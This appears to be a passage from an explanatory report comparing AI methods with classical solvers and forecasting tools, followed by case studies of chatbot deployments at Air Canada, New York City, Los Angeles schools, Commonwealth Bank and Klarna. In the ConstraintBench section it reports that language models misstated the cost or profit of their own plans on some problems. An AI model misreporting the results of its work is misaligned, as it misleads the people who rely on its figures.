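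Two years later, machine learning clearly won the M5 competition, which used 42,840 series of unit sales at Walmart, from single products up to company totals. *Forecasting with trees* (2021) recounts that entries built on gradient-boosted trees took the top ranks. This method fits a small decision tree to the data, then fits each new tree to the errors that remain. According to *M5 Competition Virtual Awards Ceremony* (2020), a set of notes from the event, the best entry was 22.4% more accurate than the best statistical benchmark, and its creator was an undergraduate with no forecasting experience. *Blending gradient boosted trees and neural networks for point and probabilistic forecasting* (2023) describes this result as the opposite of what earlier M competitions had found.

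Machine learning probably did better in M5 because it had more data to learn from. *M5 accuracy competition* (2021), the organisers' paper, reports that the competition added other data that might explain sales and used groups of related series. A program trained on thousands of products in the same shops can apply what it learns from one product to another, while exponential smoothing treats each series separately.

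An ordinary buyer should expect a gain of less than 22.4%. Only 7.5% of the teams beat the organisers' best benchmark, a simple form of exponential smoothing. A firm that commissions a forecasting model can't assume it will get one of the best, even if some of the other teams were surely beginners. According to notes from the awards event, gains were also smaller at the lower levels of the hierarchy, and there was little or no gain at the extremes of the forecast range. A shop orders stock product by product and has to plan for unusually high demand, so it needs accuracy where the gains were smallest.

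Both competitions took place before Google, Amazon and others released large pretrained forecasting models, so the competition results do not show which method is most accurate in 2026. A firm can compare methods on its own data by running exponential smoothing alongside the new model for a few months.

### Neural networks against a greedy rule

A dispute in optimisation that began in 2022 shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Suppose the repair firm has a long list of jobs, and some pairs clash because they need the same van or spare part. Each job can be drawn as a dot, with a line between any two that clash. The firm wants the largest set of dots with no lines between them, which mathematicians call a maximum independent set.

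A team at Amazon published a graph neural network for such problems in Nature Machine Intelligence. Such a network repeatedly updates the numbers for each dot using those of neighbouring dots. The team concluded that the network "performs on par or outperforms existing solvers" and could handle millions of variables.

For independent sets, however, the team had compared the network with only one other algorithm, which was slow. In *Modern graph neural networks do worse than classical greedy algorithms*, Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi (2022) tested a simple greedy rule that repeatedly picks the dot with the fewest lines and crosses out that dot's neighbours. On random graphs where every dot has five lines, the rule found sets 6% larger than the network's. On graphs with a million dots, it ran more than 10,000 times faster, using a laptop. Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi considered the greedy rule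 a minimum standard for any new method, since other classical algorithms do even better.

The Amazon team (Schuetz, Brubaker and Katzgraber, 2023) replied that this comment singled out one problem on sparse graphs, where each dot has few lines and greedy rules are bound to do well. On a different problem with denser graphs, their network had typically come within about 1% of the best results. They also improved the network by changing its design and raising the penalty for including two linked dots. It then matched the greedy rule on graphs with three lines per dot, but still did slightly worse on graphs with five.

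The reply also reports that, with a simpler final check, the network's running time grows as n^0.8, where n is the number of dots, compared with n^1.15 for the greedy rule. The network's running time therefore grows more slowly, but the network may still be slower than the greedy rule on every problem a firm will face. For example, if the greedy rule takes one second and the network takes 1,000, doubling the number of dots raises those times to about 2.2 and 1,740 seconds.

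Wu, Zhao and Arora (2025), in *Unrealized Expectations*, tested newer AI methods on the same problem. They compared them with the greedy rule and with KaMIS, a specialised classical solver. KaMIS ran on a single processor thread for at most 24 hours. The AI methods had powerful graphics chips and up to 96 hours, including training. These are some of the average set sizes on random graphs with 3,000 dots and about 100 lines per dot:

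| Method | Average size of the set found |
|---|---|
| KaMIS | 201.5 |
| iSCO, a sampling method that runs on a graphics chip | 200.4 |
| DiffUCO, a diffusion model | 194.1 |
| LTFT, a reinforcement-learning method | 184.0 |
| Greedy rule | 183.6 |
| DIFUSCO, another diffusion model | 171.4 |

iSCO, the closest rival to KaMIS, does not learn from examples. Wu and colleagues tested PCQO, a newer method that takes a similar approach to the Amazon network, which they did not rerun. On graphs with 10,000 dots, PCQO found smaller sets than the greedy rule at every density, although more tuning might have improved its results. On small graphs, several AI methods matched KaMIS or came very close. Most methods also did about equally well on two collections of real networks, probably because those problems were easy. In such cases the greedy rule is the better fit because it gives a similar answer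 without training.

Wu and colleagues also looked at the order in which LTFT chose dots and found that it had learned to behave much like the greedy rule. Neither method removes a dot it has chosen, whereas KaMIS can undo an early choice that blocks several better ones.

### Asking a language model for the answer

A language model that writes a plan from start to finish has a similar problem, because it commits to the first assignments before it has worked out the last. Recent models can draft and revise at length before they answer, which should help. *ConstraintBench* (Tso, Schmittou and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works.

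In February 2026, six models each made one attempt at 200 planning problems, 20 of each of ten types, without a solver or feedback. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2-pro and o4-mini, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview. A program then checked each plan against every constraint and compared it with a solution that the Gurobi solver had proved optimal.

The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, produced feasible plans for 65% of the problems, and for 30.5% its plan was within 0.1% of the optimum. Results varied greatly by type of problem:

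| Type of problem | Feasible plans, average of six models | Median optimality gap of feasible plans | Share of feasible plans within 0.1% of the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing sites for facilities | 85.0% | 9.41% | 0% |
| Production mix | 83.3% | 0.03% | 68% |
| Order fulfilment | 79.2% | 1.16% | 14% |
| Scheduling jobs on machines | 76.7% | 1.32% | 45% |
| Shift rosters | 70.8% | 0.00% | 60% |
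| Investment portfolios | 66.7% | 1.11% | 15% |
| Vehicle routes | 41.7% | 9.85% | 0% |
| Packing items into bins | 26.7% | 0.00% | 53% |
| Project planning | 8.3% | 4.35% | 30% |
| Assigning crews to tasks | 0.8% | 7.04% | 0% |

The crew figures in the last two columns describe a single plan, the only feasible one among 120 attempts.

In the vehicle routing tests, GPT-5.2, o4-mini and GPT-5.2-pro produced feasible routes 65% to 80% of the time, while the other three models did so only 10% of the time. The most common mistake was arriving outside a customer's delivery window. None of the feasible routes were optimal, and half were at least 9.85% longer than necessary.

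Nearly three in ten of the models' attempts at shift rosters failed, often because they broke rules on fatigue or rest between shifts. But 94% of the feasible rosters were within 5% of the optimum.

Each model also misreported the cost or profit of its plan on 20 to 34 of the 200 problems. In one case, GPT-5.2-pro produced a correct assignment but gave a total 2.3 times the true one.

Tso and colleagues do not recommend using a model's direct answers in real operations. They think that having the model write the problem out for a solver is more reliable in most cases. The laboratories have since replaced the models tested. Because the study used only 20 problems of each type, its scores are better evidence of large differences between types than of the exact rate for any one type.

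### Asking for a model that a solver can solve

In *Improving Natural-Language Combinatorial-Optimization Accuracy in Resource-Constrained Language Models via Formal Abstractions*, Sharma and Sharma (August 2026) compared direct answers with solver code on the same 300 scheduling problems, taken from the research literature and written out in ordinary language. Some involved ordering jobs on machines, and others involved planning a project with limited staff or materials. The aim was always to finish as early as possible.

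They tested 13 models in two ways, and some of the smaller models in a third:

- In the direct condition, the model wrote out the schedule itself.
- In the solver condition, it wrote code for CP-SAT, the free scheduling solver in Google's OR-Tools.
- In the third condition, it described the problem in SDDL, a small language that Sharma and Sharma designed for scheduling. A separate program then turned the description into a CP-SAT model.

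SDDL has only seven commands. A language model might write one line to specify that task A takes three hours on machine 0, and another to require that A finish before B starts. It does not have to invent variables or write formulas, so it has fewer chances to make a mistake. The staff-rostering templates described earlier work on the same principle.

These are the shares of problems for which selected models produced a feasible schedule:

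| Model | Direct answer | Solver code | SDDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57.0% | 53.3% | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.7% | 56.7% | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.3% | 51.7% | not tested |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 23.7% | 21.7% | 55.3% |
| Devstral Small 2 24B | 1.3% | 7.0% | 28.3% |

The solver helped most models a great deal. GPT-5.5, the newest model in the test, did slightly better without one, but that difference is small enough to be chance. When GPT-5.5 wrote schedules directly, its median feasible schedule took 36.7% longer than the best known, whereas with solver code the median matched it.

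The jump in direct answers from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 shows how quickly such results can go out of date. The results also depend on which problems are tested. Claude Opus 4.6 found feasible schedules for 80% of the machine-scheduling problems in ConstraintBench but under 5% of the problems here, so neither figure is a general success rate.

A solver alone did not improve the results of the small model Qwen 3.5 27B, because the model's code often failed to run or to return a schedule. SDDL cut these failures from 62.7% to 16.0%, and the model then performed about as well as much larger ones. Sharma and Sharma did not test SDDL on the largest models, so it is unclear whether they would improve too. The result matters mainly to firms that want to run a small model on their own computers.

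All these figures come from a single attempt. Agents can correct their code and try again, which probably helps explain why the best agent in *OR-License* had a higher success rate.

However, many failures produce no error message. In research that Peran and colleagues survey, only 21% to 31% of failures were pure coding errors. The rest were silent mistakes in formulating the problem, like the missing constraint in the technician example. On a set of retail problems with many interacting rules, code from DeepSeek-V3.2 produced a feasible result 91.1% of the time but described the problem correctly only 0.5% of the time. For a version of Claude Opus, the figures were 72.1% and 22.6%.

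One remedy is to change a number in a constraint and solve again. If the firm halves the number of vans and the plan's cost stays the same, the model may have left out the limit on vans. This check raised Claude Opus's score to 31.1%. It is not conclusive, since a limit that does not affect the best plan will also produce no change.

Published success rates also call for caution because Peran and colleagues report errors in 15% to 54% of the reference answers in common benchmarks. The best systems score 97.3% on a popular set of simple problems but 57% on a set of industrial problems, whose reference answers have the highest error rate.

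### Training a language model on solved problems

A result from 2025 favours direct answers, but the model was trained to give them. In *Large Language Models as End-to-end Combinatorial Optimization Solvers*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on seven kinds of problem, including delivery routes and factory schedules. For each kind, specialised solvers solved 500,000 examples, and the model learned to imitate their solutions.

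After training by imitation, the model sometimes broke constraints slightly, such as by loading a van a little beyond its capacity to shorten the route. Only 59% of its delivery plans were feasible. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward plans for meeting each constraint as well as for quality, which raised the share to 80%. Finally, they had the model generate eight plans for each problem and kept the best feasible one. This produced a feasible plan for every test problem of six kinds and for 94% of those of the seventh kind, independent sets. Average optimality gaps ranged from 1.03% to 8.20%.

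The small model easily beat the general-purpose models in the comparison, including GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, which are now old. It also beat many simple heuristics, though its lead shrank on larger problems. On delivery problems with 70 to 100 stops, its average gap was 7.2%, compared with 8.8% for OR-Tools and 6.1% for a standard heuristic that merges routes wherever this saves distance. The merging heuristic's average gap stayed between 4% and 6% on all sizes of problem. The language models' feasible routes in ConstraintBench had a median gap of nearly 10%, but those problems were harder because customers had delivery windows.

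Jiang and colleagues also report that their model beat Gurobi's solver on routing when both had the same short time limit, and that it could outperform language models that write solver code, especially on large problems. But they measured how far its solutions fell short of those from the specialised solvers that had supplied its training examples. A firm that already has such a solver would gain convenience but get somewhat worse plans. The researchers acknowledge that their model is still less efficient than lightweight heuristics. It may be most useful to a firm whose staff cannot operate a solver but want quick answers to familiar kinds of problems.

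### Asking for a new algorithm

Language models can also write a heuristic that a firm then runs without them. AlphaEvolve, a Google system from 2025, searches for algorithms this way. A fast Gemini model proposes many changes to a program, and a stronger one handles the most important changes. The system scores the resulting programs and builds on the best.

Peran and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve discovered a scheduling heuristic that Google now runs on Borg, the system that assigns work to machines in its data centres. This is stronger evidence that the tool fits the problem than a benchmark score would be, because Google had an established scheduler to compare it with and a large financial interest in choosing well. But outsiders cannot repeat the test without Google's computers and data. Repetition matters because FunSearch, an earlier Google system, found its best-known mathematical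 result in only 4 of 140 runs.

*Agent-written heuristics versus commercial solvers on unsolved job-shop benchmark instances* (Albrecht, Frazzon and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI agent could replace a commercial solver. The agent was Claude Code, running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, which are much newer than the models used in the other tests. It could use only free software and code it wrote itself. The researchers published every run in November 2026, including the failures.

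In a job-shop problem, each job must visit certain machines in a fixed order, and each machine can handle one job at a time. The aim is to finish all the jobs as early as possible. The researchers' main example has 100 jobs, 1,000 machines and 100,000 operations. The best published schedule was 533,080 time units long, and the commercial solver OptalCP had needed three hours to find it.

In the best session, the agent first wrote four conventional programs, which were poor. After 42 minutes it noticed that the machines stood idle about 90% of the time while the jobs rarely waited, and it turned the problem round. Instead of looking for the shortest schedule, it fixed a target finishing time T and gave every operation a window in which to start:

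earliest start = the start time if the job never waits

latest start = earliest start + (T − total working time of the job)

For example, if a job has 100 hours of work and the target is 110 hours, an operation that would start at hour 40 without waiting can start at any time from hour 40 to hour 50. The schedule meets the target if every operation stays inside its window, so the only remaining problem is that some operations overlap on the same machine. The program repeatedly picks two overlapping operations and shifts one, along with its neighbours in the same job if necessary. Once no overlaps remain, it lowers the target and starts again.

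Four minutes after the change of approach, the agent had a schedule of length 540,999, and by the end of the session it had one of length 527,000. The session lasted 102 minutes and cost $10.07. No schedule can be shorter than the longest job, which has length 522,298, so the final schedule was at most 0.9% longer than the optimum.

Albrecht and colleagues then ran the agent's program, unchanged, on all ten problems in the same family. It beat the published record on every one. On two, its schedule was only as long as the longest job, so no shorter schedule is possible. They also ran two commercial solvers, CP Optimizer and Hexaly, on the same computer for the same length of time, 30 minutes. On average, the schedules from the agent's program were 0.5% above the lower bound, compared with 3.3% for Hexaly and 3.8% for CP Optimizer.

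The agent also did well on a second type of problem, where each operation can use any of several machines. On 32 unsolved problems, its program's results were on average 0.3% above the earlier records, compared with 0.8% for CP Optimizer with the same computing power and 2.0% for Hexaly. CP Optimizer found better schedules for some of the problems. In later sessions, agents tried to improve these programs and closed eight more problems across the two types by finding schedules equal to the known lower bound.

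The third type added robots that carry jobs between machines. For this type, the researchers gave the agent papers and feedback. Its program set seven new records on ten problems where the robots are the bottleneck. On 21 others, where the machines are the bottleneck, a published method based on CP Optimizer beat it 20 times and tied once. The agent had designed the program around how the robots move, so the program helped little when shorter trips could not speed up the schedule.

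A general-purpose solver may perform worse than a specialised program on one kind of problem, but it is easier to adapt when the requirements change. If the repair firm's insurer imposes a new rule, someone can add it to the solver's model as a constraint. If the firm uses a custom heuristic instead, it may need another session with the agent, and the new program may be worse than the old one.

Results also varied between sessions. On the 100,000-operation problem, the six sessions with Opus 5 ended between 527,000 and 533,386. Nine of the ten sessions with Sonnet 5 ended between 535,930 and 554,332, and the other produced no schedule. A firm could afford to run several sessions and keep the best program, since the median cost was $12.72, while a developer's subscription to CP Optimizer starts at $320 a month. These figures exclude the time people spend setting the task and checking the results.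 The researchers wrote independent programs to verify every schedule, and a firm would need to do the same.

The choice of problems favoured the agent. Albrecht and colleagues picked large, unsolved problems that were easy to check and on which commercial solvers were often far from the lower bound. They ran the commercial solvers with standard models and default settings, which an expert might have improved. Problems in real factories are also less regular and have more kinds of constraint. Even so, the result weakens the assumption that a firm with a hard scheduling problem must choose between a commercial solver and a chatbot. The programs that beat the solvers were built from familiar search techniques and run on an ordinary computer without any AI.

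### What optimisation users combine

Many firms that use solvers already combine them with AI. Gurobi's *2025 State of Mathematical Optimization Report* (2025) draws on answers from nearly 500 professionals. When it announced the results in September, Gurobi (2025) reported that 81% worked in organisations that combined machine learning with optimisation on at least one project, the same share as in the two previous years. The survey does not record how they did so, but one natural arrangement is to forecast demand with machine learning and plan with a solver, as in the technician example.

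Generative AI was much less common. Only 6% combined it with optimisation, while 24% were experimenting and 30% were interested but had not started. The most popular suggested use was help with writing models or code (51%), followed by interfaces for business users (45%). Both uses keep the solver, as in the tests where language models did best with a solver's help.

There was little sign in the survey that AI was displacing optimisation staff. In 2025, 77% of respondents worked in organisations with more than one optimisation professional, up from 68% a year earlier. In the previous edition, Gurobi found that 98% said their operations research teams were growing or stable. A later summary by Gurobi (2025) cites a US Bureau of Labor Statistics forecast of 24,100 additional jobs for operations researchers by 2034.

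Gurobi sells a solver and surveyed people who use optimisation at work, so its figures cannot measure how many firms chose a chatbot instead. A specialist who lost a job to an AI tool, or a firm that dropped its solver, would probably not appear in the sample. The share of organisations with more than one specialist is also a crude measure, because an organisation that cut its team from ten specialists to two would still count. The respondents answered in 2025, about a year before agents wrote programs that beat commercial solvers for around $10.

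## Chatbot launches and reversals, 2022 to 2026

No short program can check a chatbot's replies to customers the way one can check a schedule against every constraint, so an organisation that launches a chatbot needs another way to find out whether its answers are right. Several organisations found out from customers, reporters or their own staff, after they had released the chatbot to the public or announced the savings.

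### A bereavement fare

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt needed to fly from Vancouver to Toronto after a grandmother's death. Air Canada explained its reduced bereavement fares on a web page and answered questions by telephone. Its website also had a chatbot, which told Moffatt that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the bereavement fare page, which stated that the policy did not cover requests made after the trip.

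Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for flights there and back, applied for a refund within a week and spent months emailing the airline. In February 2023 an employee conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said Air Canada had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The airline still would not refund the difference, so Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

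Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. Air Canada also pointed out that the correct policy was on another page. Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

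The ruling does not record why Air Canada launched the chatbot, and the airline never told the tribunal what kind of program it was. Moffatt used it a few weeks before the release of ChatGPT, so it may well have been an older program that chose from prewritten replies. The case is therefore weak evidence about large language models, but it is better evidence about whether the tool fit the problem, because the airline already had a page with the right answer. A search box that led Moffatt to that page, or a chatbot that displayed its text, would have worked better.

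One award of C$812 will not trouble an airline, but a few expensive mistakes can cancel out many small savings. A chatbot that replaces an employee's answers saves money only if

saving per question > share of wrong answers × average cost of a wrong answer

Suppose each question the chatbot handles saves C$6 of an employee's time, and each wrong answer costs C$650. One mistake uses up the savings from 108 questions, so the chatbot has to be right more than 99% of the time to save money. Most wrong answers cost the company far less, often because the customer never acts on them or never complains. A company can therefore tolerate more errors about baggage sizes than about refunds.

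### New York's guide to business rules

New York City's small business services department worked on a chatbot that answered business owners' questions about city rules. City officials knew about the Air Canada case, and The Markup (2024) quotes the department's commissioner, Kevin Kim, telling a panel, "That can't happen to government." By early April 2024, journalists had found the chatbot advising business owners to break the law.

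The city already had a website for businesses and a general information service, 311. Mayor Eric Adams's administration added the chatbot in September 2023 to give business owners an easier way to check the rules. It was part of MyCity, a programme promoted as a "one-stop shop" for city services. A contractor who worked on the chatbot recalled that Kim's team always asked "How do we get to yes?" and did not let concerns slow the project.

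Reporters from two newsrooms, The Markup and THE CITY, tested the chatbot with ordinary questions. Its answers implied that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips and that landlords could turn away tenants with federal housing vouchers. Other answers permitted shops to refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids, and failed to give the correct minimum wage. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that Adams promised to fix the problems, and that the city added a warning not to treat the replies as legal or professional advice. The warning made the chatbot much less useful, because owners who had to check its answers on the city's website could have looked there first.

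Two years after the launch, the city and its auditors still could not agree on how good the answers were, as the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) records:

| | City's figure | Auditors' figure |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate answers | Over 95% of the prompts in its count | 84.8% to 92.7% of the questions users asked |
| Negative ratings | About 2.25% of all responses | 71% of people who gave a rating |

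In July and August 2025 users asked more than 2,200 questions, but only 70 people rated an answer, 50 of them unfavourably. The city's method counts everyone who didn't rate an answer as satisfied. The auditors' figure covers only the 3% who did, and annoyed people may be more likely to leave a rating. The city could have found out how often the answers were right by having officials who know the rules grade 300 of them, chosen at random. If 90% were right, the margin of error would be about three and a half percentage points. The city could also have graded the replies of 311's human staff to the same questions, which would have given it the baseline it lacked.

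The auditors also tried the chatbot themselves. When they asked how a business should dispose of its rubbish, it first said it had no information, then gave a detailed answer on the second attempt. It could not help with a question about summer camps for a "kid 5 year old" but could when the auditors wrote "5 year old kid". Even writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" changed the results. The auditors worried that this sensitivity to wording would mostly hurt people with learning disabilities or limited English, who might have gained most from a tool that accepts ordinary language.

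MyCity also lacked a much simpler tool, an eligibility warning on its childcare application form. By October 2025 families had sent 140,760 applications through the website, and 46% of them were ineligible. An optional screening tool compared the child's age and the household's income with the programme's limits, but the form itself did not. The auditors recommended adding a warning to the form. City officials objected that state law reserves eligibility decisions for social services agencies, and that there are exceptions, for example for homeless families. The auditors replied that a warning would not decide eligibility. It might have saved thousands of families a pointless wait, though nobody has shown that the city skipped it in order to build a chatbot.

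Mayor Zohran Mamdani took office in January 2026 facing a $12 billion budget gap. He soon singled out the chatbot, calling it "functionally unusable" and saying it cost about half a million dollars. By 4 February the city had taken it down and was directing visitors to its main website. The chatbot was a small part of MyCity, on which the city had spent more than $100 million.

New York still uses AI. According to City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026), the 311 app lets residents upload a photo, which Microsoft's AI matches to the right type of service request. A resident who photographs a pothole can see at once whether the app has chosen the right category, which is easier than a shopkeeper checking a chatbot's answer about the law on tips.

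### Los Angeles and a failing supplier

The Los Angeles school district, the second largest in the United States, lost its chatbot when the supplier ran out of money. The district had launched the chatbot, "Ed", in March 2024. Education Week (2024) reported that it was part of an effort to help pupils catch up on learning missed in the pandemic. Ed summarised each pupil's academic results and drew up an individual plan. It could also tell pupils, in several languages, what was for lunch and when their bus would arrive.

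These jobs need different tools. The district already held lunch menus and bus times, and an ordinary app can display them without a language model. A chatbot is more useful for explaining a school's records to a parent who speaks little English. Producing an individual learning plan is harder still, and a tool that does it should be compared with a teacher who knows the child. The district bought everything from one small company, AllHere, so even the simple functions depended on AllHere's survival.

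Three months after the launch, AllHere's chief executive had left and the company had furloughed most of its staff. LA School Report writes that the district took the chatbot, Ed, offline because nobody at AllHere remained to supervise it. By then the district had paid about $3 million of a five-year, $6 million contract. Three months was too short to learn whether Ed improved attendance or marks.

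A whistleblower from AllHere had also raised concerns about how the company handled pupils' data. He told the Los Angeles Times (2024) that the flaws could be fixed, but that AI had advanced so much in a year that it might be more efficient to start again. A buyer on a long contract for custom-built AI therefore risks still paying for the product after it is out of date.

The district's superintendent, Alberto Carvalho, had championed Ed, and its collapse remained a problem for him for the rest of his tenure. AllHere filed for bankruptcy in September 2024, and two months later prosecutors charged its former chief executive with fraud. The FBI searched Carvalho's home and office in February 2026, and he resigned in June. *Lessons Learned About Bold Tech Initiatives From the LAUSD Chief's Departure* (Peetz Stephens, Prothero and Vilcarino, 2026) notes that he denied any wrongdoing and that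 prosecutors had not charged him with a crime.

The district had an earlier warning in 2013, when it announced an iPad for each of its 650,000 pupils, but teachers had too little training and few classes used them. The FBI investigated the iPad contracts too, and ended its inquiry without charges. Natalie Milman, a professor of educational technology, told Peetz Stephens and colleagues that districts should test any tool on a small group before a district-wide launch. Louisville's schools had skipped that step with their bus routes. Another researcher, Rachel White, warns districts not to let a trusted colleague's recommendation replace their own checks. Relying on recommendations in this way can start an informational cascade.

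### Forty-five jobs at Commonwealth Bank

In June 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia put an AI voice bot on its enquiries line. The bot asked callers what they wanted and passed them to a suitable specialist, which many companies do with a menu of numbered options. A spokesperson told iTnews that automating simple queries would let staff concentrate on harder ones (*CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*). In late July the bank announced that it no longer needed 45 customer service staff.

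Commonwealth Bank and its staff disagreed about whether its chatbot had reduced calls. Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots* reports the bank's statement that the bot had cut calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* says that calls were rising and the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones. The union took the bank to Australia's workplace tribunal, partly because the bank would not share its figures.

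Both descriptions could be accurate. Suppose the line took 50,000 calls a week in May and would have taken 55,000 in August without the bot. If the bot handles 2,000 of those, staff must answer 53,000, which is 3,000 more than in May, even though the bot works as the bank described. The bank had to compare actual calls with the number it would have received without the bot to measure the bot's effect, but it needed a forecast of total calls to decide on jobs.

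The bank's own figure of 2,000 calls a week also seems small for its planned cut of 45 jobs. That is about nine calls a day per person, which would fill a working day only if each call took most of an hour. The bot may have saved further time by sending callers to the right specialist, but the bank would have had to measure that too.

Call centres have a standard method for calculating how many staff they need, which goes back to formulas that the Danish mathematician Agner Krarup Erlang published in 1917. A planner enters the expected number of calls, their average length and the wait that callers should tolerate. If the planner expects too few calls, the resulting staff number will be too low. According to the union, managers admitted making much the same mistake by not properly considering that the rise in calls would last for months.

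In August the bank reversed the decision and apologised. It told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant. The 45 employees could keep their roles, move to another job in the bank or leave with a payment.

The bank kept the technology and expanded it. By 2026, an AI agent it had developed with Microsoft was sending each customer's message to either another AI program or a person. iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank* quotes a manager as saying that about 84.6% of self-service messaging interactions in May 2026 were resolved without leaving the messaging channel. The figure comes from a Microsoft case study and excludes telephone calls, and it is unclear how the bank counts customers who give up. Even so, it suggests that the 2025 reversal was about staffing rather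 than a judgement that the bots were useless.

### Klarna and the work of 700 people

In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of its customer service chats. Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents and expected it to improve profits by $40 million that year. The company also reported that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents and that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%.

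Klarna also had reasons to want attention, because it had begun 2023 with steep losses and was reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public (Fortune, 2024). The figures may still be accurate, but Klarna chose which ones to publish, and investors were part of the audience.

One striking figure was that customers now resolved their problems in under 2 minutes, down from 11. This comparison probably overstates the time the assistant saves. If two-thirds of questions were easy and took a person 5 minutes, and the rest were hard and took 23, the average would be 11 minutes. If the assistant handled only the easy questions, its time should be compared with 5 minutes. The fall in repeat enquiries is more persuasive, because customers who get a wrong answer often ask again, though some give up.

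Sequoia Capital, a Klarna investor, said in its introduction to a podcast episode, *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski on Getting AI to Do the Work*, that every company it talked to wanted to know how to get a support tool like Klarna's. Some of these companies may have had customers and support questions similar to Klarna's. Any that acted on the announcement alone were relying on one month of results that Klarna had measured itself.

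In mid-2025 Klarna began recruiting people again. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that human agents would provide a VIP service while AI dealt with the easy questions, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*. The company planned to recruit some of these agents from its customers, who could log in when demand was high. The analyst Kate Leggett told Customer Experience Dive that Klarna was "almost the poster child for bad AI deployment". She said that customers had complained of generic answers and of an assistant that could not handle complicated problems, and that Klarna had laid off people who knew the company well.

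But the assistant was handling more work than before. GPA's *[Sweden] Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025) reports that in November 2025 Siemiatkowski said it was doing the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved $60 million. Klarna still said customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents. Leggett's criticism and Klarna's average can both be true. If thousands of people quickly learn when their next payment is due, their good ratings can outweigh the bad ones from a few hundred who cannot get a disputed charge removed.

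The renewed hiring was therefore a partial reversal. Klarna had tried to automate too wide a range of questions, then brought people back for some of them. Klarna's accounts do not show whether the assistant saves more money than it costs. In the third quarter of 2026 revenue rose by 12% and the net loss shrank, but Retail-News' *Payment* (2026) attributes the better results to more payments and slower growth in transaction costs. In the same week Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026) announced a personal assistant for WhatsApp and iMessage that finds and buys products. This is a different task from customer support, so the support figures do not show how well the new assistant will work.

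### Advising the person who answers

The best evidence on AI in customer support comes from a company that kept its agents and gave them an AI tool. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by chat for a business software company. The tool used an early OpenAI language model to follow each conversation and suggest replies and relevant documents. Agents could send, edit or ignore its suggestions.

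The company gave agents the tool at different times, so the researchers could compare agents who had just gained access with those still waiting, and allow for changes that affected everyone. Their main measure was the number of problems an agent resolved per hour.

This number rose by 15% on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents gained about 30%, and the quality of their work also improved. The most experienced and skilled agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell slightly. This is probably because the tool had learned from past conversations what the best agents tended to write, so its suggestions helped beginners but offered little that was new to experts. An earlier version of the paper found that agents with two months' experience who used the tool performed as well as agents with more than six months' experience who did not.

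A gain of 15% is modest compared with Klarna's claim. It means that about 87 agents with the tool could do the work of 100 without it. The estimate is far more trustworthy, however, because it compares the tool with trained agents using the company's existing systems. The study covered only one company and had no group of customers who dealt only with a chatbot, so it cannot prove that using AI to advise agents is better than using it to replace them.

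It is better for the tool to suggest replies to agents than to answer customers directly, mainly because agents can catch its mistakes. If 5% of the suggested replies are wrong and agents catch four out of five of these, only 1% of customers get a wrong answer. An Air Canada employee who knew the bereavement policy could have deleted the sentence about the 90-day deadline before Moffatt saw it. An agent can also look at an unusual case, ask a colleague or make an exception, and the company keeps people who know what to do when the tool fails.

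Beginners gain most from the suggestions but are also the least able to recognise a bad one. Anyone who approves hundreds of good suggestions may also stop reading them carefully. A firm that relies on agents to catch errors should take a sample of wrong suggestions and check how many the agents catch.

Not every question needs a person. If a customer asks when a payment is due, a program can read the date from the account, and having an employee approve the reply adds cost without adding much safety. It is sensible to automate questions that have a definite answer on record and leave those that call for judgement to people. Commonwealth Bank's newer system similarly passes sensitive conversations to a specialist, while the AI summarises the conversation and suggests replies for the specialist to use.

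### What the public hears about

Counting well-known cases like these would exaggerate how often chatbots fail. There would be no public ruling in Moffatt's case if the chatbot had answered correctly. Reporters, auditors and unions also tend to investigate when they suspect a problem.

Other biases work in the opposite direction. Companies and their suppliers publicise good results, as Klarna and Microsoft did, and many poor projects end before any customer sees them. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, point out that research on abandoned AI has mostly examined systems that were already in use. Using the literature, an incident database and a survey of practitioners, they find that organisations abandon AI for many reasons besides harm, including poor data, cost, lack of expertise and changing priorities. They add that stopping can be a good decision. Outsiders will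 rarely hear about a firm that tests a chatbot for a month and drops it, even though the firm may have spent its money well.

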